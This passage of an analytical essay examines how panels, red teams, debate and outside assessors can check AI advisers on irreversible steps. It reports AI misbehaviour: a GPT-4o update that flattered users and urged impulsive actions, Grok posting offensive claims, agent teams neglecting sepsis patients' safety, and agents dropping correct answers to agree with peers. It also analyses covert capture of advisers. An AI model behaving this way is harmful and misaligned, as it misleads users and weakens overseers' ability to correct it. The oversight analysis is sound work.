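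Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise cover for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker, and pointed out that agencies could already dissent from the estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official estimators, since the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not assess either side's work without saying who was right. He wanted competing teams, each making the best case for what the evidence seemed to show, arguing that experts in bureaucracies grow attached to positions they have long defended and often seek consensus in hedged analyses.

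Moynihan gives a good reason to appoint critics who disagree with the main assessment, but his reason does not justify letting people who already want a different answer choose those critics. Wallop's test, accuracy, is the right way to judge a red team when outcomes are known in time. They are not known before an irreversible step, so actors have to judge the red team partly by who chose it and how it worked. Team B also suggests that outside critics are most useful on narrow questions that evidence can settle, although one exercise is not enough to establish this.

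### The climate working group

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five scientists to review mainstream climate science critically. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Issues Report Evaluating Impact of Greenhouse Gasses* (2025) called them independent and stressed their varied expertise. Curry (2025), one of the five, published the foreword to their report, in which Wright called for open debate and invited public comment. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), the blogger Francis Menton defended the group's standing, placing its members among the top people in the field.

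Critics thought the team had been chosen for its conclusions. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* described all five members as well-known contrarians, and more than 85 scientists wrote a rebuttal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Wright picked this rival group shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment.

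The report came out alongside a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The proposal cited the report 22 times, according to *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) by Environmental Defense Fund, which had sued over the group. The fund also quotes an email in which an official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding.

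American law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and work in the open. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that this law covered the group but refused to issue an immediate order against the group, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). In January 2026 the judge declared that the department had broken the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports. The judgment concerned how the department had formed and run the group, not whether the group's scientific claims were correct.

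The agency repealed the finding in February 2026 anyway, but on legal grounds. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that the agency disclaimed any reliance on the group or its report in a footnote to the final rule. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Opponents were still challenging the repeal in court in August 2026.

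People who already doubted the official assessments helped choose the members of both Team B and the climate group. Team B argued that officials had underestimated a danger, while the climate group argued that officials had overestimated one. If a step can't be reversed, a critic who plays down the danger beforehand can do more damage than one who exaggerates it.

In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, a single adviser approves the step worth −1 about 16% of the time. Averaging its estimate with that of an equally accurate, independent critic cuts this to 8%. But if the critic overrates every step by 1 on average, the rate rises to 24%, and any such bias above about 0.6 makes approval more likely than it would be with no critic. A laboratory that wants to take a step should therefore not choose its own red team.

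### Debate before a judge

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that sustaining a lie would be harder than refuting one.

Experiments in 2024 partly supported the idea that AI debate improves judgment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-generation models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate. Model judges did so 76% of the time, against 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task. Judges did better with a debate than with one AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also consistently beat letting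 the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

A laboratory usually knows more about its own system than a regulator does, so a debate could reveal a test result that the laboratory had left out or misdescribed. Debate is less promising when both sides and the judge have the same limited evidence. No passage in a document shows which of two theories about an unprecedented disaster is right, so the judge may prefer the one that sounds better.

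### False consensus among agents

AI agents can also debate without a judge, by reading one another's answers and revising their own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that this could make a group less accurate. Agents often abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging mistakes. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate. Both papers relied mainly on small models released by 2024, so stronger models may behave differently.

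Advisers who drift towards agreement can mislead an actor even if the group's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time, but its reliability depends on the margin. A unanimous verdict is right almost 99% of the time and a three-to-two verdict only 70%. If the advisers talk first and the minority always joins the majority, every verdict is unanimous, but still only 84% are right. An actor who sees only the final vote can no longer tell which verdicts are more reliable.

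Recording each adviser's estimate before discussion would preserve that warning. The advisers could still exchange arguments afterwards, and the panel could publish their estimates from before and after the discussion. If an adviser changed its estimate without citing new evidence or a specific error, the panel could count the original.

### Teams with a safety lead

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether criticism within a team of AI agents makes its work safer. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only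 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But when the task was to recommend news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave on another.

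Srinivasan and colleagues tried six forms of review. Dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager had to approve each piece of work, following either ordinary instructions or instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the finished program's safety and authorized to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and gave it to the programmers with their tasks. With both, teams did about as well as lone agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, only Opus 4.6 teams still fell clearly short, by 8 points. The lead alone helped less consistently, and the specification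 alone gave modest, uneven gains.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, a lone agent scored 24 points higher than a team on safety, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. Appointing a lead changed the behaviours, while the specification barely affected them and probably worked by making each agent's choices more cautious. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on the news task.

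These results support part of the case for authority. Reviewers who could only approve or return separate pieces of work achieved little, while a lead who could change the whole program achieved much more. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. An ethics lead with authority over the team made Opus 4.1's proposals more ethical than a lone agent's.

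In another version of the sepsis task, the manager's authority alone did not reliably close the gap either. Programmers had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do, but programmers who never tested the finished program had little to report. An authoritative adviser that only answered the questions laboratories brought to it could fail in the same way.

The lead used the same model as the other agents, so its success came from its duties and powers, not from better judgment. The agents had to act on a danger that the instructions already described, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a lead would correctly estimate an unfamiliar risk. The experiment also used a lone agent's balance between lives and money as the correct one.

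A safety lead is easiest to appoint inside one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several organisations' agents share a system, no single organisation controls all of it. Five rival laboratories would have to agree on a lead's powers, just as they would have to agree to obey a pooled verdict.

### Delay, doubt and shared blind spots

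Criticism takes time. In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). AI critics can write objections in minutes, but people may need months to run the tests that would answer them. That delay is often worth accepting before an irreversible step. It does more harm if a rival may go first, or if the step would reduce some other danger.

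A standing red team can also raise doubts whether or not they are justified. If a critic objects to 95% of dangerous steps and 80% of safe ones, an objection raises the estimated chance of danger from 10% to only about 12%. Actors would soon learn to ignore such a critic, even when it was right. People who want to go ahead can also use doubt to dismiss a warning. One safeguard would be to let a red team delay a step but never approve one that the main adviser had refused. A critic chosen for its optimism could then do little harm, although an unduly pessimistic one could still delay good steps.

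A critic that shares the adviser's blind spots may do harm by making the advice look better tested than it is. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to answers whose errors resemble their own. If the errors of an adviser and an equally accurate critic correlate at 0.6, averaging their estimates cuts the chance of approving the step worth −1 from 16% to 13%. An independent critic would cut it to 8%. A laboratory that counted the review as independent would therefore think it had halved the risk, when the actual reduction was only about a sixth.

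## How people and institutions use several advisers

When no rule binds people or institutions to the advisers' combined verdict, they have to weigh the answers themselves. They may give too much weight to a majority, lose confidence when the advisers disagree, or keep only the answer they wanted.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave AI advice to 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person predicted one of three things: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made a prediction, read the advice with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. One, three or five advisers were assigned to 260 of the participants.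 The other 88 had three advisers with human names, faces and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. Having three advisers instead of one raised average accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

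Participants made poor use of the advice. Anyone who copied one adviser would have scored 70%, more than the typical participant scored on the dating task with either one adviser or three. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people who chose among opinions rarely did better than the simple average of those opinions.

The table gives the share of final answers that matched the majority of a five-adviser panel.

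| Split among the advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Four to one | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Three to two | 53% | 67% | 61% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced agreement on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task. Participants still became more accurate on all three tasks after seeing a four-to-one split. After a three-to-two split, they became less confident on two tasks and did not become significantly more accurate on any. These results fit Sasahara and colleagues' assumption that people who see more dissent are at least as likely to doubt the majority.

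A dissenting adviser makes people rely more on their own judgment, which helps when the majority of advisers is wrong but hurts when it is right. On the income task with three advisers, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when the panel unanimously disagreed, but 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. Participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 46% of the time when it was divided.

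The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by checking their features one at a time. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. Unlike a chatbot, the trees could not answer questions or adapt their arguments to the reader. Tsuchiya and Baba also chose trees that were equally accurate but often disagreed, whereas language models differ in skill and share many mistakes. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to agreement and dissent, not about how often real AI advisers would agree or be right.

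The effect of unanimity is also hard to isolate because the advisers probably agreed more often on easy cases, where people needed less persuading. And the participants had no stake in the answer, whereas a laboratory director may have spent years and a lot of money on the step in question.

Even so, the near-automatic agreement with unanimous panels is worrying, because when Kohli's nine language models all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

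### Adviser shopping

Participants in the experiment could not choose how many advisers to ask, but a director can, and may keep asking until one approves. In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, one adviser wrongly approves a step worth −1 about 16% of the time. If the director asks three independent advisers and goes ahead if any of them approves, the step is taken 40% of the time. With ten advisers, this rises to 82%.

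A director who shops among three advisers is as dangerous as three actors who can each act alone. If five directors each shopped among three different advisers, at least one would take the harmful step about 92.5% of the time. If all five shopped among the same three advisers, this would happen 40% of the time, compared with 58% if each director followed a separate adviser. Limiting the number of advisers on the market might therefore restrain shoppers better than requiring more variety.

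A director can shop for approval without intending to. After a refusal, the director may seek a second opinion as an ordinary precaution, and a third after another refusal, but see no need to check an approval. This habit leads to the same 40%. If the director instead checked only approvals, and went ahead only if all three advisers agreed, each adviser would in effect have a veto.

Shopping also makes an approval less informative to everyone else. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, an approval from one adviser chosen in advance raises the chance that a step is good from 50% to 84%. An approval that a laboratory picked from three answers raises it only to 71%, and one picked from ten only to 55%. A regulator cannot tell which figure applies unless the laboratory also discloses the refusals.

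### Credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates their credit risk. The theory of ratings shopping predicts that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. If a company can get preliminary ratings from several agencies and publish only the highest, the published rating will tend to be the one with the most optimistic error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of two ratings is on average 0.56 above the truth, and the highest of three is 0.85 above. This bias grows as the agencies disagree more, so it should be worst for complicated bonds that are hard to value.

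Credit rating agencies may also lower their standards to win customers. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes an account of parts of the market where issuers hired the agency that required the least extra investor protection for its top rating. In that account, "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

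The two causes need different remedies. Publishing every preliminary rating would expose an issuer that had picked the most favorable of several honest ones. Publication would help much less if all the agencies had relaxed their standards, because their ratings would then share the same error.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose. Their ratings also became less closely matched to the returns investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but there is no obvious reason they would make the ratings worse at predicting default. But the changes only coincided with Fitch's growth, and Becker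 and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

This result raises a concern about any diversity rule that lets laboratories choose their own advisers. In the bell-curve model, adding an adviser doesn't change the existing ones, but in a market they may become more lenient to keep their customers. A developer that sells advice to laboratories would be tempted to do the same if approvals sold better than refusals.

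The comparison fails in one important respect if the actors are altruistic. An issuer can profit from a flattering rating even if it is false, because investors bear much of the loss. An altruistic director wants to know the truth, so they could correct for having picked the best of three answers by subtracting 0.85 from it. The harmful step would then go ahead about 9% of the time, instead of 40%.

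However, the correction works only if the director remembers every adviser consulted and admits that the choice was selective. Even without any thought of profit, a director who sincerely believes that their laboratory is the most careful may find an approval more convincing than a refusal. Real laboratories also have investors and rivals, so their directors' motives are probably mixed.

Bond investors also get better feedback, because borrowers default often enough for them to learn which rating agencies were too generous. An adviser on irreversible steps could be too generous for years without anyone being able to prove it, so shopping for a lenient adviser might be less common than in the bond market but harder to detect.

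### Who assesses AI companies now

AI companies have begun to let outsiders assess their safety work. These assessors are human organisations, not AI advisers, but who chooses them and what they can publish matter for similar reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

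In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI. OpenAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In early December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

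The companies choose their own assessors, much as issuers choose rating agencies. In September, OpenAI listed four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

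Some of the terms reduce the pressure on evaluators to please the company they evaluate. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Rating agencies, by contrast, earn fees from the issuers they rate.

The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with the terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI.

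| Assessor | What the company controls | What the assessor can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them | Its findings, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Its conclusions and how any redactions limit them |
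| Transluce at OpenAI | Approves staff, decides on access and can request redactions | Findings about released models only, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority will see the evidence that the public can't.

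In its public report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other experts cannot fully check them or tell whether a second assessor who agreed had relied on the same evidence.

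Outside assessors can still publish unwelcome judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Publishing such findings is the weakest of the three powers an authoritative adviser could have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on companies' decisions.

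Critics also doubt that the assessors at OpenAI will see enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

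OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so they are not a panel of advisers judging the same step. Mowshowitz quotes three of these tasks: Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour), and Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The fourth assessor, Transluce, will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests.

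Dividing the work this way covers more areas but leaves fewer checks on each finding. If each assessor has an 80% chance of noticing a serious fault in its area, then with two independent assessors in the same area, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them noticed it. With one assessor per area, the chance stays at 80%, however many other areas the company opens to inspection.

There is no announced rule for combining the assessors' findings into a decision. The headings of OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but not how to combine findings. The assessors address four different questions, so their answers could not be averaged. Even similar assessments may be hard to combine. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare,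 according to EconoTimes.

METR comes closest to being a common assessor. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered Google and Meta. Using one assessor makes it easier to compare companies and harder for any of them to shop around for a lenient one. But a danger that METR's methods overlook could go unnoticed at all four. This is a serious possibility because researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments.

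Governments could make it harder for companies to shop for lenient assessors by appointing the assessors or assigning them at random. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A requirement to publish every completed assessment would prevent a company from showing only the most favorable one, regardless of who appoints the assessors.

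### When many actors follow one adviser

Outsiders can be misled even if nobody shops for advice. They often see what each laboratory decided but not which adviser it consulted, so they may count five laboratories that followed one AI as five independent opinions. Other laboratories may then copy the decision. When people copy earlier decisions and disregard their own evidence, economists call it an information cascade.

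In a simple example, laboratories announce in turn whether a step is safe. Safe and dangerous steps are equally common, and each laboratory makes a separate assessment that is right 70% of the time. The first two laboratories announce that the step is safe, but the third laboratory's own assessment is that it is dangerous. Two favourable assessments and one unfavourable one still leave a 70% chance that the step is safe, so the third laboratory reasonably announces that it is safe too. That announcement adds no evidence, so the fourth laboratory faces the same choice and makes the same announcement, as do all the others.

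Twenty announcements may therefore contain no more information than the first two. If laboratories follow their own assessments when the evidence is evenly balanced, such cascades end in the wrong answer about 16% of the time.

If the first two laboratories had consulted the same AI, also right 70% of the time, their announcements would reflect only one assessment. The third laboratory's contrary assessment would balance it, leaving a 50% chance that the step is safe. But if the third laboratory does not know about the shared adviser, it will still estimate a 70% chance that the step is safe and join the others. Everyone then follows the AI, so they are all wrong 30% of the time, almost twice as often as before.

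An observer who suspects a common source should find agreement less persuasive. If five laboratories independently judge a step safe, it is safe almost 99% of the time. If they all asked one AI, it is safe 70% of the time. Five independent laboratories would all agree only 17% of the time, while five users of one AI that always gives the same answer would agree every time. If the observer initially thought the two explanations equally likely, unanimity therefore raises the chance that the laboratories shared an adviser to 85%, and the chance that the step is safe is about 74%.

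More agreement can then be less reassuring. The same calculation gives a 76% chance that the step is safe when three laboratories agree, but only 71% when ten do. After the third, each matching answer is stronger evidence that the laboratories all asked the same system than that the system was right.

An AI's accuracy affects whether its warnings become public. Two independent favourable announcements put the odds that a step is safe at about 5.4 to 1. If a third laboratory consults an AI that is right 95% of the time, a warning from it carries odds of 19 to 1 against the step being safe, which outweighs the announcements. The laboratory will break with the others, and those who recognise how accurate its AI is can follow. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, its warning carries odds of 1.5 to 1, so the laboratory will join the others and nobody else will learn that the AI disagreed.

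Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could also create a false impression of independent support deliberately, by cheaply copying AI agents to form an "artificial majority". Their participants usually gave up a correct answer when three advisers all contradicted it, and most people could not easily tell three separate advisers from three copies of one.

Laboratories could prevent much of this confusion by disclosing which model and version they consulted, and whether they had first seen other laboratories' decisions. Observers could then count the separate advisers rather than the laboratories that followed them or one another, and give less weight to advisers known to make similar mistakes. Without this disclosure, an observer who assumed that every laboratory had asked the same AI could make the opposite error and count five independent warnings as one.

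## What happens when the single adviser is wrong

An adviser that everyone obeys must be right each time someone proposes a harmful step, so the risk of a harmful approval grows with the number of such proposals. In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, suppose they bring ten separate proposals, each worth −1, to one adviser over the years. With the same error spread as before, an unbiased adviser approves each one about 16% of the time, and all five laboratories obey. If its errors on different proposals are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.841^10, or 82%.

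The table compares this with other arrangements. A bias of +1 means that an adviser overrates every step by 1.

| Who decides | Chance that at least one of ten harmful steps goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory follows its own independent adviser | 99.98% |
| One adviser, biased by +1 | 99.9% |
| One unbiased adviser | 82% |
| Average of five unbiased advisers, correlation 0.6 | 70% |
| Average of five independent advisers, one biased by +1 | 31% |
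| Average of five independent, unbiased advisers | 12% |

A persistent bias removes nearly all of a single adviser's gains over a long period. The biased adviser's estimates of these proposals centre on zero, so it approves each one half the time. A panel protects against a bias that only one member has, but if all five members overrated every step by 1, the figure for their average would also be 99.9%. Even without bias, much of the panel's advantage disappears at a correlation of 0.6, the level Li and Hai estimated for models from different families.

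The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors on different proposals are independent, apart from any constant bias. But an adviser that relies on a mistaken theory may repeat the same error. If an unbiased adviser made exactly the same error on all ten proposals, the chance of at least one approval would fall from 82% to 16%, but whenever it approved one it would approve all ten. The average number of harmful approvals is 1.6 in both cases. Repeated errors are therefore less dangerous than independent ones if the first disaster would be final, but no better if the harms add up.

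A bias of 1 point would be easy to find if outcomes were known. The average of nine independent errors typically lies within about a third of a point of the true bias, so nine past judgments would usually be enough. Irreversible steps leave no such record. Several advisers can partly make up for this because their estimates for the same proposals can be compared, which is impossible with a single adviser. If one adviser's estimates run 1 point above the average of four independent others, the gap after twenty proposals will be about four times its expected random variation, even if nobody ever learns the true values.

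### A stricter threshold

The operator of a single adviser could require a higher estimate before approving anything. This table shows how that would affect the ten harmful steps and a good step worth +1.

| Estimate must exceed | Unbiased: approves any of ten harmful steps | Unbiased: misses a good step | Biased by +1: approves any of ten harmful steps | Biased by +1: misses a good step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
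| 0 | 82% | 16% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 98% | 7% |
| 1 | 21% | 50% | 82% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 84% | 21% | 50% |

An unbiased single adviser would need a threshold of about 1.24 to match the 12% that five independent advisers achieve. It would then miss 59% of good steps, compared with 1.3% for the panel.

Raising the threshold by 1 exactly cancels a bias of +1, but the operator has to know about the bias. If an operator chose a threshold of 1 as a precaution, the chance of at least one harmful approval would be 21% with an unbiased adviser and 82% with a biased one, and the operator could not easily tell which it had.

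### Banks that fail together

Financial regulators have a similar problem with common-cause failure, because the safest choice for each bank can be the most dangerous for the banking system. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studied this with mathematical models. A bank lowers its own chance of failing by spreading its money over several kinds of asset. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, they become more likely to fail at the same time, and the economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures.

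Suppose two banks can each invest in two assets. In any year, each asset independently has a 9% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses at least a quarter of its money. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each fails 10% of the time and both fail together 1% of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the assets, they survive a 30% loss in one asset but fail if both assets lose 30% or either loses 80%. Each bank's chance of failing drops to 2.8%. But the banks now hold identical assets, so they always fail together, and the chance of a double failure rises from 1% to 2.8%. Splitting the money is worse for the economy if a double failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one.

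Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another. Laboratories choosing advisers may need similar encouragement. If one adviser is slightly more accurate than the rest, each laboratory has reason to pick it, and all five end up with the same blind spots.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. Banks do more harm by failing together than by failing separately, but a single laboratory can cause all the harm by taking the irreversible step, so five simultaneous mistakes would be no worse than one. Common-cause failure matters more when the other actors could have contained the damage. If one laboratory adopts a faulty method for securing its AI system, the other four may be able to help it recover, but not if they all adopted the same method on the same advice.

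The legal scholar Roberta Romano used the financial crisis of 2007–2009 to argue against making bank rules the same everywhere. When common rules lead banks into strategies that go badly wrong, Romano (2019) warns, the damage spreads worldwide instead of staying within one regulator's territory. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* similarly criticizes Basel III, the current international banking standards. Most banks now use its standard models, which identify the same risks in the same assets, so under stress the banks all try to sell at once. It also argues that detailed rules shift responsibility for judging risk from banks to supervisors, who can examine only a small part of what banks disclose. Laboratories with an authoritative adviser might similarly stop judging danger for themselves and consider only whether the adviser will approve a step.

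### One update for every user

An AI company can change its adviser for every user within a day or two. OpenAI did this on 24 and 25 April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try too hard to please people, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

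Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about another day.

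An adviser that urges impulsive action has much the same fault as the one biased by +1 in the model. OpenAI could not have relied on the users who preferred it in the trial to report the fault. The company also expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it, so a person who got bolder advice on Friday than on Wednesday had little reason to suspect the software.

A waiting period would help with faults that people notice quickly. If approvals took effect only after a week, OpenAI would have withdrawn the April update before anyone could act on its approvals. The adviser's operator could also run each new version on old proposals and explain every changed verdict before making its answers binding. Neither measure would reliably catch a small shift in how the adviser judged one rare kind of danger, which is much harder to notice than flattery.

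Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, changed suddenly at least twice in 2025. In May it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that had bypassed its review process. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said a software update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One of them told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people.

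These faults were easy to see because Grok posts in public. If the May explanation is right, one person could change the answers everyone received by getting around a review. An authoritative adviser would need much stronger protection than that review provided.

### Capture by an owner or a government

Some changes to Grok's instructions were deliberate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users accused it of tilting to the right. Another new instruction told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). VentureBeat had already observed that Grok's answers sometimes seemed to reflect Musk's views, whether by accident or design.

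This shows that an owner can change what an adviser treats as credible without changing any evidence, though it does not prove that Musk set out to make Grok repeat his opinions. Outsiders could criticise the July instructions because xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after the May incident. Publication would be less useful if an owner made the change during training, because nobody can read a trained model's dispositions the way they can read written instructions.

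The owner of a captured adviser could leave it honest on 99 proposals and tilt it only on the hundredth, the one the owner cares about. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this. If the captured adviser decides alone, the harmful step is certain to go ahead. If it is one of five and the other four are honest and independent, a majority vote approves the step 12% of the time, compared with 3% if all five were honest. Averaging the advisers' estimates would offer less protection than a vote, since one extreme estimate can swing the average.

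A government could capture an adviser too, by ordering its developer to change it and keep the order secret. It might then get its own risky programmes approved and its rivals' refused. Rival governments would have to consider this possibility even if it never happened, and any that stopped obeying the adviser would bring back the unilateralist's curse. An adviser whose verdicts bind everyone is also more useful to control than one among many, so it would need to withstand more determined attempts at capture.

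### When people stop checking

People can catch an adviser's mistake if they have formed their own opinion of the step. Suppose a harmful step goes ahead only if both the adviser biased by +1 and a human reviewer as accurate as a laboratory director approve it. If the reviewer judges independently, the step passes both checks 8% of the time. If the reviewer copies the adviser in four cases out of five, it passes 42% of the time, close to the 50% with no reviewer.

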